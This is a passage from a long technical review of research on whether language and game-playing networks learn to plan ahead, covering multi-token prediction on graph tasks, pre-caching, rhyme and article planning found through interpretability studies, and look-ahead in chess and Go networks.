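Multi-token prediction adds the intermediate cases to the loss. At each position, the network predicts the next token and one or more later tokens, each through its own output layer. It still reads the true earlier tokens during training, and after training it can generate text from the next-token output alone. In the example graph, a model that has read the question and the opening 4 must predict the 8, which is two steps back from the target. With two-token training, it must also predict the 2, which is only one step back.

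Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, using star-shaped graphs with two arms of five nodes. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent however much data they used. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100 per cent with 500,000 examples.

They then tried binary trees, which fork at every intermediate node. The cheat doesn't work there, because the previous node doesn't determine the next one. Next-token training improved with more data and larger models, which it had not done on star graphs. Multi-token training was still better in most settings, particularly when data or parameters were scarce, so predicting extra tokens must help in some way beyond blocking the cheat.

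In the Countdown puzzle, the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in (97 − 40) / (14 − 11) = 19, so the first number written depends on the whole solution. Accuracy rose from 60.3 per cent with next-token training to 64.9 with seven-token training, while two-token training brought almost no gain. Accuracy rose much more on 3-SAT, from 10.4 to 87.5 per cent. In that puzzle, the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions.

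### How the extra token leads back from the goal

Huang and colleagues also prove why the extra token helps, for a stripped-down transformer with two attention layers and a star with two arms of three nodes. One of their examples has the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. The question gives the target 0 and then the start 3, and the model has to write 6. The input is therefore

3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3

The network can solve this in two layers. In the first layer, each position copies the token just before it. The last position, which holds the start node, picks up the target, 0, and the 0 in the edge "6 0" picks up the 6. In the second layer, the last position finds the matching 0 in the edge list and copies the 6 stored there. The network thus carries out the backward procedure before it outputs anything.

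Multi-token training leads the network there in stages. The second token of the answer is the target, which always comes just before the last position of the input, so the loss on that token trains the first layer to look one place back. In the simplified model, this part of the loss acts directly on the first layer, so an untrained second layer can't interfere. Once the first layer works, the second only has to learn to match labels.

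Next-token training pushes the first layer in the wrong direction. While the second layer is untrained, it averages over all positions, so the loss rewards the first layer for attending to positions where the correct answer, 6, might be. The answer is never just before the last position, because the target is there. The loss therefore lowers the first layer's weight on the preceding token and raises its weight on more distant ones.

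The proof depends on the small model, in which Huang and colleagues fix the layer each output reads from and train the second layer with the first already in its final form. They based the choice of layers on the weights of a trained network. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect next-token training to learn to work backward easily on an arm of only three nodes. Huang and colleagues have therefore proved the failure only for this network and starting point. They did see the same backward attention pattern in an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained with multi-token prediction on stars with five arms.

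### Learning to search other graphs

Path-stars are unusually uniform graphs. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim and He, 2024) trained small transformers on more varied ones. Given a list of edges, a start and a goal, the models had to predict only the next node on the path. Models had failed to learn path-stars from this kind of single-node target, but here every position could attend to every other, and training used an unlimited supply of new graphs.

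Whether the model learned to look ahead depended on the training graphs. In randomly generated graphs, the model rarely needs to look more than one or two steps ahead to tell the right branch from a wrong one. A model trained on these did poorly when five steps were necessary. Another model was trained on graphs designed to require every distance equally often and to offer no helpful shortcuts. After 883 million examples, it was nearly perfect on every type of graph tested, including stars. A third model, trained on distances up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

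The researchers reconstructed how the network searched by altering its internal connections and observing the effects. Each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges these sets. For example, if the network has stored that 1 leads to 3 and 3 leads to 5, it records that 1 leads to 5. Each merge can double the distance covered, so the range grows exponentially with the number of layers. The network repeats this operation everywhere, and that regularity weakens Bachmann and Nagarajan's exponential-search argument.

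*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine whether two nodes are connected if no shortest route in the graph is longer than 3^L steps, which is 27 for three layers. Training graphs within that limit push the network toward an exact method, while graphs with longer shortest routes push it toward a crude rule based on how many connections each node has. When the researchers removed the graphs beyond the limit from the training data, ordinary transformers learned the exact method too. Training examples that are too hard for a model to solve can therefore make it worse at look-ahead.

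Saparov, Kim and He found that learning became harder as graphs grew, and that larger networks didn't solve the problem. Letting the model write out its search step by step made the task easier to learn, but the model still struggled on larger graphs. They conclude that future transformers won't learn to search robustly with standard training. That is a long extrapolation, because their evidence comes from very small networks. The main one had six layers and a hidden state of only 16 numbers per position.

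### Paths stored in the weights

Some researchers test whether a model can plan routes from memory by training it on many paths through one fixed graph, then giving it only a start and a target. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier findings that models trained on next-token prediction get over 90 per cent right when the training data contained a path to the target from the start or from a node one step away. Accuracy falls to about 60 per cent when the nearest such node is two steps from the start.

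They explain the drop with a one-layer model that gives each candidate node two scores. One measures whether the node is next to the current node, and the other whether it leads to the target in the training paths. So if some paths go from A to B and others from B to C, but none from A to C, next-token training doesn't teach the model that A leads to C.

Two-token training can fill some of these gaps. Suppose the model has learned that k is next to m and that m leads to the target. When m appears two steps ahead in a training path, the loss on m also raises the score for k as a way to the target. The extra token passes knowledge about one node back to its neighbour, whereas in the path-star task it provides an easier lookup.

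The same mechanism can also teach a model steps that don't exist. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny linear model on two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. With next-token training, the model learned only the steps in the routes. Two-token training also strengthened a step from A to D, which neither route contains, because D leads to E just as C does. To prevent this, they add losses that keep the network's predicted later states close to the states it actually reaches, and they report fewer illegal shortcuts on synthetic graphs and Manhattan taxi routes.

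Accurate next-token prediction can also give a false impression of how well a model has learned such maps. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work on the taxi routes in which models predicted the next turn almost perfectly but produced invalid routes and broke down after small disturbances. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) indicates in its title that success also depends on the shape of the graph when the connections come from training examples instead of the prompt.

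### From graphs to web text

Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, blame next-token prediction for many weaknesses of language models, including poor long-term planning, and cite the path-star result as evidence. Bachmann and Nagarajan are more cautious. They say they haven't shown the failure in very large models, and that it is unclear whether it extends to ordinary text.

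Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that their argument extends to fiction. In their example, Bob, a friend of the hero Alex, suddenly turns on him and is defeated. As he dies, Bob reveals that he was a double agent who had orders to attack Alex and failed on purpose. An author has to decide on the secret before writing the attack. But a model that has already read the attack and the confession can easily predict the resolution, so it soon stops learning from that part of the story. They conjecture, but didn't test, that the model would learn to write arbitrary betrayals and then force explanations onto them.

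Frydenlund doubts that the failure carries over to training on web text. In his experiments it disappeared when each arm's edges stayed in order and the question came first, and it eased on small graphs when the training mixed arms of different lengths. Web text doesn't generally consist of scrambled edges or problems of one fixed size. He also conjectures, with little testing, that meaningful labels would make a graph easier to rebuild. Saparov, Kim and He offer some evidence that words don't help. When they replaced edges with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", the models had the same trouble with larger graphs. But those words were as meaningless as the original number labels, and the models had learned no other language.

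GPT-2 large had learned from real text, and it still guessed the first node after training on path-stars. It is a weak test of current systems, because the model dates from 2019 and some later ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, train with multi-token prediction. Many current models can also write at length before they answer, and the path-star task would be trivial for a model that wrote "7, 2, 8" first. But having room to write isn't enough. When Frydenlund trained models to list the nodes of the correct arm in any order before giving the path, they never learned to list them backward, which was the easy way.

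The fiction example is also less uniform than a path-star. Some novels show the double agent receiving his orders before he attacks, and others put the confession one page after the betrayal instead of 200. The training data in a whole library therefore includes both easy and hard versions of the problem, like Frydenlund's mix of arms of different lengths. His models learned only the short arms from that mix, and nobody has measured how often web text supplies cases of intermediate difficulty.

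## Do language models trained on prediction plan ahead anyway?

Next-token training can teach a network to compute something several words before using it. Training scores each prediction separately, but the network uses its earlier activations when it makes later predictions, so an error on one word can change how the network learns to process the words before it.

### Where the pressure to look ahead comes from

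In the sentence "Seven tickets at £12 each came to a total of £84", the word after "each" is "came", which doesn't depend on the price. A language model can still multiply 7 by 12 at "each" and store the product in its activations. When it reaches the second pound sign, its attention layers can read the product from that earlier position. This helps because the model has a fixed number of layers for each token, and a calculation that starts only at the pound sign may not fit into them.

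Training rewards the early multiplication because the loss on "84" depends on the stored product. The gradient of that loss runs back through attention to the word "each" and adjusts the weights so that the network stores something more useful there. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this down by imagining a separate copy of the network's weights at each of the n positions in a text:

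$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

Here ℓ is the total loss, ℓ_j is the loss on the prediction made at position j, and θ_i is the copy of the weights at position i. The terms with j = i improve the prediction of the next token. The terms with j > i change what the network computes at position i to improve later predictions.

No term in the training loss rewards the network for choosing a token that makes later tokens easier to predict. Suppose writers continue a certain sentence with "a" 70 per cent of the time and "the" 30 per cent, and the words after "a" are easier to predict. A network that matches those frequencies has an average loss of 0.61 on that token. If it gave "a" a probability of 0.9 instead, the loss would rise to 0.76. Its loss on the later words would stay the same, because teacher forcing would still show it "the" in 30 per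 cent of the texts. The network's predictions can't change the text it is trained on, unless its own output is included in the text for a later round of training.

People plan when they write, though, and a predictor can gain by inferring what they had in mind. A person who writes "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" has already chosen the noun when writing "an". A network that infers the noun first will give "an" a higher probability, which lowers its loss on that token. Looking ahead would also have lowered the loss on the path-star task, but networks often failed to learn the task, so training doesn't always produce look-ahead even when the loss rewards it.

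### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Researchers can often predict a model's later tokens from its present activations, and Wu and colleagues consider two explanations. In the first, pre-caching, the network computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help later, such as the product of 7 and 12. In the second, which they call breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and that information happens to be useful later too.

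"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" measures pre-caching with myopic training, which blocks the gradient of each loss from reaching the activations of earlier positions. Later positions can still read those activations, but nothing trains the earlier positions to prepare for later ones. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one.

The first experiment uses a task that is very hard without pre-caching. At each position, the network receives a random number x and a switch. The answer is x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. A two-layer transformer can compute one sine at each position in its first layer and add up ten stored sines in its second. Without stored sines, it has to compute all ten in a single layer.

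With ordinary training, the network learned to store the sines even when the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time and about nine in ten of them were never needed. In that case, the ordinary model's error was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10, compared with 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

The gap between ordinary and myopic training was much smaller on real text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million short texts. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that couldn't read earlier positions. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of reading earlier text without any training to prepare for later tokens. It was slightly better than the ordinary model on the first few tokens of a text, where it could use all its capacity to predict the next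 word, but it soon fell behind.

A small gap could hide a large trade-off, in which the ordinary model loses a lot of accuracy on the next token and makes up for it on later ones. To check this, the researchers trained another network that used the ordinary model's stored activations but had to predict only the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so GPT-2 was giving up very little next-token accuracy.

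The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues call it non-negligible in the largest. They started from weights produced by ordinary training instead of training from scratch, so this is weaker evidence about how much pre-caching a large model needs. The texts were at most 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation.

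### A rabbit at the end of the first line

Rhyming verse requires longer preparation, because the last word of a line has to fit both the rhyme and the sense. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude. According to the company's account for general readers, they had expected the model to write word by word "without much forethought".

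To trace how the model arrived at "rabbit", researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model using 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that ideally stands for one concept, such as a word or a rhyme. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline token at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second line.

When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it to fit. The "rabbit" features had also promoted the word "like", through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", the change affected the last word only if they made it at the newline. In 25 other poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent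 of the time. With "green" injected, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

That line no longer rhymes, so the injected word overrode the rhyme scheme. The injection shows that features at the newline can control a whole line, but it may be stronger than anything that happens in normal use. The suppression experiment is better evidence because it removed something the model had computed by itself, and the wording changed several words before the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model didn't plan in the rest or their features missed the plan. They also describe their cases as successes, since their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

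### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested much shorter plans in openly available Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Choosing "an" before "accountant" is about the simplest case that requires both forward planning (towards the noun) and backward planning (choosing an article that fits the noun).

The test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, and 105 of them required "an". Every model was good at choosing "a", the more common article. The two smallest models chose "a" every time, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did somewhat better. Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

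The smaller models often had information about upcoming words but didn't use it in time. In a second test, the model reads about some dogs leaving and has to write "is" or "are" before the number that remain. Small models wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". They had computed the number, and they gave the right one even when the researchers supplied the wrong verb.

To test whether the noun determined which article the larger models wrote, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that represented the noun and were active just before the article. Setting those features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" in cases they had originally gotten right. Multiplying them by five in cases the models had gotten wrong made "an" much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features didn't help. Neither zeroing nor boosting the noun features had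 much effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because a model can write "a" by default.

When the researchers froze every feature except those for "accountant", so that these could act on the output only directly, the effects became much weaker. Most of the influence therefore ran through intermediate features, such as one that promotes "an". This counts against the simpler explanation that the activity for "accountant" happens to point in the direction of "an", which would make the article a by-product. Another possibility is that the models treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but this is much harder to argue for "is 1".

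The small myopia gap in GPT-2 isn't evidence against this sort of planning. Working out "accountant" lowers the loss on "an", the very next token, so a myopic model could also learn to do it. The noun is then already in the network's activations, as a breadcrumb, when the network needs to write it. By contrast, storing the product of 7 and 12 is pre-caching but not backward planning, because it has no effect on the words between "each" and "84".

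Even planning one word ahead was inconsistent. The models did poorly when they had to choose between *el* and *la* before a Spanish noun, and few planning features were active there. On ten Chinese sentences that needed a measure word (a word like "head" in "four head of cattle"), replacing one noun's features with another's produced the second noun's measure word about half the time at best. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn planning piecemeal, where it lowers the loss enough to justify the capacity it uses.

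### Rhyming without much of a plan

The same researchers looked in the Qwen models for rhyme planning like that in Claude's "rabbit" example. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model write the second. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time.

The larger models showed little sign of a plan when they began the second line, and they did most of the computation for the rhyme near the end of that line. There, features that mark the approaching end of a verse line became active and directed attention to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyming sound were stored. Those features then promoted a word that rhymed. When the researchers boosted the end-of-line features early in the second line, the models produced a rhyme more than two words too soon.

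To test for backward planning, the researchers first replaced the stored rhyme with a different one while the model wrote the second line. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is forward planning. The researchers then cut the last word off both the new line and the line the model had originally written, and had the model finish each one with the new rhyme still in place. If the new line had led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often from the new line than from the original. It did so about equally often from both.

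There were also slight signs of planning. In a few couplets, a feature for the final word was active a word or two before it appeared, as with "night" in the phrase "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features while a model continued a children's story, it sometimes wrote a phrase that led up to the feature's word, as in "a recurring dream". But only about 10 per cent of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the context to it.

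### What a probe can't show

Many claims about planning rest on probes, small classifiers that predict later words or moves from a model's activations. Researchers have used them on language models and on networks that play chess or the box-pushing game Sokoban. Even when the output isn't easy to predict, a probe may detect information that the model never uses.

Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduced a new animal. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt could often predict which animal would appear. They then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In most cases the animal didn't change, and it changed to the other prompt's animal less than 10 per cent of the time. The model also didn't choose words that prepared for a particular animal. For example,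 one story introduced "a small, curious fox", though "small, curious" could describe many animals.

Neither the failed replacement nor the successful probe proves whether the model had a plan. The replacement might have failed because the model stored the same information at several positions. The probe might have succeeded because the opening sentence limits which animals are likely, so it could predict the fox in the same way a reader might guess it.

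*Where's the Plan?* also found that a model can contain information it doesn't use. On ordinary web text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. On couplets, where the rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the newline, probes at the newline did far better. Their advantage over probes at the next word grew with model size in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

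The researchers then tested whether the models used the rhyme information that the probes had found. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", copied activations from the second run into the first, and counted how often the next line rhymed with "fear". Copying the newline token's activations at every layer worked 67 per cent of the time in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7 per cent in the 13 other models. In nearly all the others, copying the activations at the rhyme word itself worked far better. Attention in those models may carry the rhyme to the newline, where a probe can detect it but later computation doesn't use it.

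### Where models keep the rhyme

The studies disagree about where the information that determines a rhyme is located. In Claude 3.5 Haiku it was at the newline, and steering anywhere else had no effect. *Where's the Plan?* finds that the information moves from the rhyme word to the newline only in Gemma-3-27B, around the 30th of its 62 layers. Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large, kept relying on the rhyme word, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes simpler ways to measure implicit planning in rhymes and question answering. According to *Where's the Plan?*, Maar and colleagues' interventions also located the information at the rhyme word in most open models of up to 30 billion parameters.

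If the rhyme information stays at the last word of the first line, the model may not need a plan. It can look up "fright" when it has to write a rhyme, as the Qwen models appear to do. If the information moves to the newline, the network has fetched the sound early, which is a weaker achievement than choosing "night" early. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads (the parts of a layer that copy information between positions) accounted for about 90 per cent of the newline's effect. The experiment counted only the final rhyme, so it is evidence of forward planning at most. In Claude, the features stood for whole words, and changing them also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

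The Gemma result also comes from only five pairs of prompts, with success rates between 40 and 90 per cent at the best layer. A second method, which adds the average difference between two rhyme schemes to the activations, showed the same pattern with more data.

### Models that have only learned to predict

Most of these results come from models trained on more than prediction. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial assistant, and the Qwen-3 models in the main experiments had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Their planning might therefore come from that later training. The clearest evidence on this comes from comparing a tuned model with its base model, which has only learned to predict text.

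The base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better than the instruction-tuned ones at choosing between "a" and "an". From 1.7 billion parameters upward, they were consistently more likely to write "an" where it was correct. The tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are", and no base model became reliable at "is". The base models could do the subtraction, since they gave the right number even after the wrong verb. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to what the models were trained on, because sentences about accountants resemble ordinary text, while instruction tuning puts more weight on mathematics.

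The comparison covered only how often the models chose correctly, and the experiments that suppressed and boosted features weren't repeated on the base models. A base model might in principle link financial records directly with "an", without representing the noun that follows.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, examined the internal features of a base model. They count a model as planning if a feature promotes a later token that isn't in the prompt, and if suppressing the feature changes the next token and something between the two, and removes the later token. By this test, the tuned version of Gemma-2-2B didn't plan "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", its reply to Claude's carrot couplet. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step.

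The same model did plan in some short programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. It wrote the list's name, a comma, and then an instruction to sort by element 1. Suppressing features for "1" before the comma made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

Nainani and colleagues classed 13 of the first 60 tasks that the tuned model solved as planning and 11 as improvisation, and the rest fitted neither label. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks and 7 of the planned ones. It often planned too, but sometimes badly. In a task that called for a formula in n, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning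 that the model already learned from prediction.

The comparison includes only tasks that the tuned model solves, so the gap of six tasks probably overstates what tuning adds. The test for planning is also easier to pass than it looks. Once suppressing features changes the next token from a comma to a closing bracket, the later "1" has no place to appear, so the other two conditions are met almost automatically. The evidence then depends on whether the suppressed features represented that "1". The researchers found that some promoted one relevant token and nine unrelated ones.

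Wu and colleagues' models were trained only on prediction, so prediction alone can certainly teach a network to store results for later. The base Qwen models make it likely that prediction also teaches a network to choose an article to fit the noun that follows. Neither result shows planning across a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude only after all its training, so its planning of the rhyme "rabbit" can't be credited to prediction alone.

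Hanna and Ameisen suspect that teacher forcing is partly why they found so little planning, since the training text supplies "an" even when the model fails to predict it. They suggest that models trained on the results of their own output face more pressure to plan. They found no sign of this in their "a" and "an" tests, where the tuned models did slightly worse, but a wrong article does little harm and the next word usually comes out right anyway. Repeating the rhyme interventions on the base and tuned versions of a model like Gemma-3-27B would be a better test, since the choice of a final word affects the whole line.

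## Do game-playing networks learn look-ahead from copying moves or from self-play?

Researchers can test where planning comes from more cleanly in board games than in language, because they can choose the source of a network's training moves and use a program to check how good each move is. The moves can come from people, a strong engine (a program built to play the game), or games the network plays against itself. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) lists chess networks that learned from self-play, from an engine's judgements, and from game records alone.

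In most of these networks, training raises the probability of a recorded move, much as next-token training raises the probability of a recorded word. The networks differ in how much calculation went into the moves they learn to predict. A person in a fast game may have spent two seconds on a move, while an engine may have examined thousands of continuations.

### Learning to predict a search

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, started from random play and knew only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its two parts. A neural network reads a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. A separate program, Monte Carlo tree search, uses the network to look ahead.

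The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest score, which is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the search tries the move more often. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program converts each move's visit count into a probability, π.

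Suppose the network gives an obvious capture a probability of 0.7 and a quiet move 0.1. The search tries the capture, finds that it loses a large group of stones a few moves later, and ends up spending 1,200 of its visits on the quiet move and 300 on the capture. Training then pushes the network's probabilities toward 0.75 for the quiet move and 0.19 for the capture. The loss is

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

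where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win the game and −1 if he lost. The middle term is the loss of next-token prediction, with a probability for every move as the target instead of one recorded token. The last term keeps the parameters small.

Each update therefore trains the network to predict, but the data come from a closed loop. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with the search choosing every move. A new network is then trained on the recent games, and it replaces the current best only if it wins more than 55 per cent of a 400-game match. Because the network guides the search, its outputs affect which positions appear in later training data. This resembles DAgger, except that the search takes the place of the expert and gets stronger as the network improves.

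A network can also learn from self-play games it didn't play. Silver and colleagues compared four network designs by training each on a fixed set of two million games from an earlier run. This training was open-loop, although a closed loop had produced the data.

### Human moves against self-play in Go

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict human moves, using amateur games from the KGS Go server. They tested this network and the self-play network on professional games that neither had trained on. The human-trained network predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves, and the self-play network predicted 49.0 per cent after three days of training.

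The self-play network nevertheless produced the stronger player, which beat the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. Klein's *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives final ratings of about 3,500 for the human-trained player and over 4,000 for the self-play one. A lead of 500 points means winning roughly 95 per cent of games. A network that plays better than people has to choose different moves where they make mistakes, which lowers its score at predicting their moves.

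The two networks also had to predict who would win the professional games. According to the paper's main text, the human-trained network did better, but in its table of errors the self-play network has the lower error, 0.177 compared with 0.207. Klein's account matches the table.

The match result doesn't isolate the effect of self-play, because the two networks' training differed in several ways. The human-trained network learned from amateurs' games, and its target was the single move the player chose, while the self-play network learned a probability for every move. The researchers also gave winner prediction a hundredth of its usual weight in the human-trained network's loss, to keep that network from memorizing results.

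Both players also used tree search during the match, so the search program gave each of them look-ahead. A bigger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move. Without search, it was slightly weaker than the 2015 program that used search to beat the European champion.

We can't tell from the bare network's rating whether it does any look-ahead itself. Silver and colleagues didn't examine its activations, but they found that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, which are forced chases that can run across the whole board, only much later in training, even though they are among the first things human beginners learn. Following a ladder takes many steps of look-ahead, so the delay might mean that long sequences were hard for the network to learn, but they didn't test this.

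### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked how much of a chess engine's calculation a network can learn to replace without searching during play. They took about 530 million different positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. The engine Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion training examples and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

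The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a program gives the network every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. Against people on Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people and programs are rated on different scales, that people resign lost games where programs play on, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

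They also ran a tournament among programs and tested them on 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which has one winning line.

| Player | Learned from | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 | 95.4 |
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | Self-play with search | No | 1777 | 56.1 |
| AlphaZero, position values only | Self-play with search | No | 1992 | 82.0 |
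| AlphaZero, complete | Self-play with search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6 |
| Leela Chess Zero, move probabilities only | Self-play with search | No | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Leela Chess Zero, position values only | Self-play with search | No | 2418 | 95.9 |
| Leela Chess Zero, complete | Self-play with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Comparing the rows requires care because the networks differ in size, design, training data and the information they receive about earlier moves.

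Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memory can't explain the network's success with them. It might have learned a compressed form of look-ahead or a very large set of rules of thumb. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while holding the number of parameters constant, reasoning that each layer could carry out one more step of an internal search. Accuracy on the puzzles was 79.5 per cent with eight layers, 81.3 with 16 and 79.5 with 32. Very shallow networks did much worse, but this is weak evidence for search because many kinds of calculation need several layers.

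The network can drift into a draw from a won position. It gives the same top value to a move that forces checkmate in three and one that forces it in five, because both are certain wins. It also doesn't remember its earlier moves, so it may start on one winning line and switch to another on the next turn. To limit this, the researchers had Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all seemed winning. The Lichess ratings therefore reflect a little help from an engine that searches.

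### What copying the best move leaves out

Ruoss and colleagues also compared smaller networks, with 9 million parameters each, trained to predict Stockfish's value for each move in a position, its value for the position, or its best move. They call predicting the best move behaviour cloning. Here that means copying an engine, because none of the networks learned the moves the human players chose.

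| Prediction target | Puzzles solved (%), same games | Rating lead over best-move copying, same games | Rating lead, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3 | 492 | 252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5 | 257 | 264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 65.7 | 0 | 0 |

A position has about 30 legal moves, so labelling each of them yields about 30 times as many examples from the same games. With equal numbers of examples, the two kinds of value were about equally useful, and the network that copied the best move was still about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues attribute much of that gap to the copying network training only on the best move in each position, while the other networks also learn how bad the bad moves are.

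How the program uses each network probably contributes to the gap too. A program that plays from values tries every legal move and compares the network's estimates, which is a step of look-ahead outside the network. The move-copying network must choose a move in a single pass, so its deficit doesn't reliably measure how much planning it learned in training.

### Keeping track of the board

A network that reads only a list of moves has to work out where the pieces are. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied Othello-GPT, a transformer that had learned to predict the next move in games of Othello from the preceding moves alone. They could read the state of the board from its activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, its predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. Adam Karvonen reported in 2024 that a language model trained on records of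 chess games also represents the board.

Othello-GPT learned to represent the board purely from prediction, but that representation is a summary of moves already made. Predicting the next move requires this representation because the position determines which moves are legal. Most of the network's training games consisted of random legal moves, so working out the consequences of a move couldn't have improved its predictions.

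Look-ahead would need a representation of future moves that affects the current choice. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes tracking the board as separate from look-ahead, because the network it studies receives the position as input.

General language models can play some chess too. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was trained on text and then instruction-tuned, read each game as a list of moves and solved 66.5 per cent of the puzzles, more than AlphaZero solved using its move probabilities alone. This is good evidence that training on text can produce useful chess ability, but the test doesn't distinguish recognition of familiar patterns from calculation.

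### A future move inside Leela

Jenner and colleagues examined the network that outputs Leela's move probabilities, without its search program. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it processes the 64 squares of the board the way a language model processes tokens. Each activation therefore belongs to a particular square, so researchers can test which squares matter.

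The researchers chose puzzles that probably require calculation. They started with 900,000 from Lichess and kept the roughly 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a smaller version could not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 for checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

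They used activation patching to find where Leela stores the information it uses. They made a copy of each puzzle with one small change, such as a missing pawn, which altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If Leela's confidence in the right move drops, the replaced activations held information it was using.

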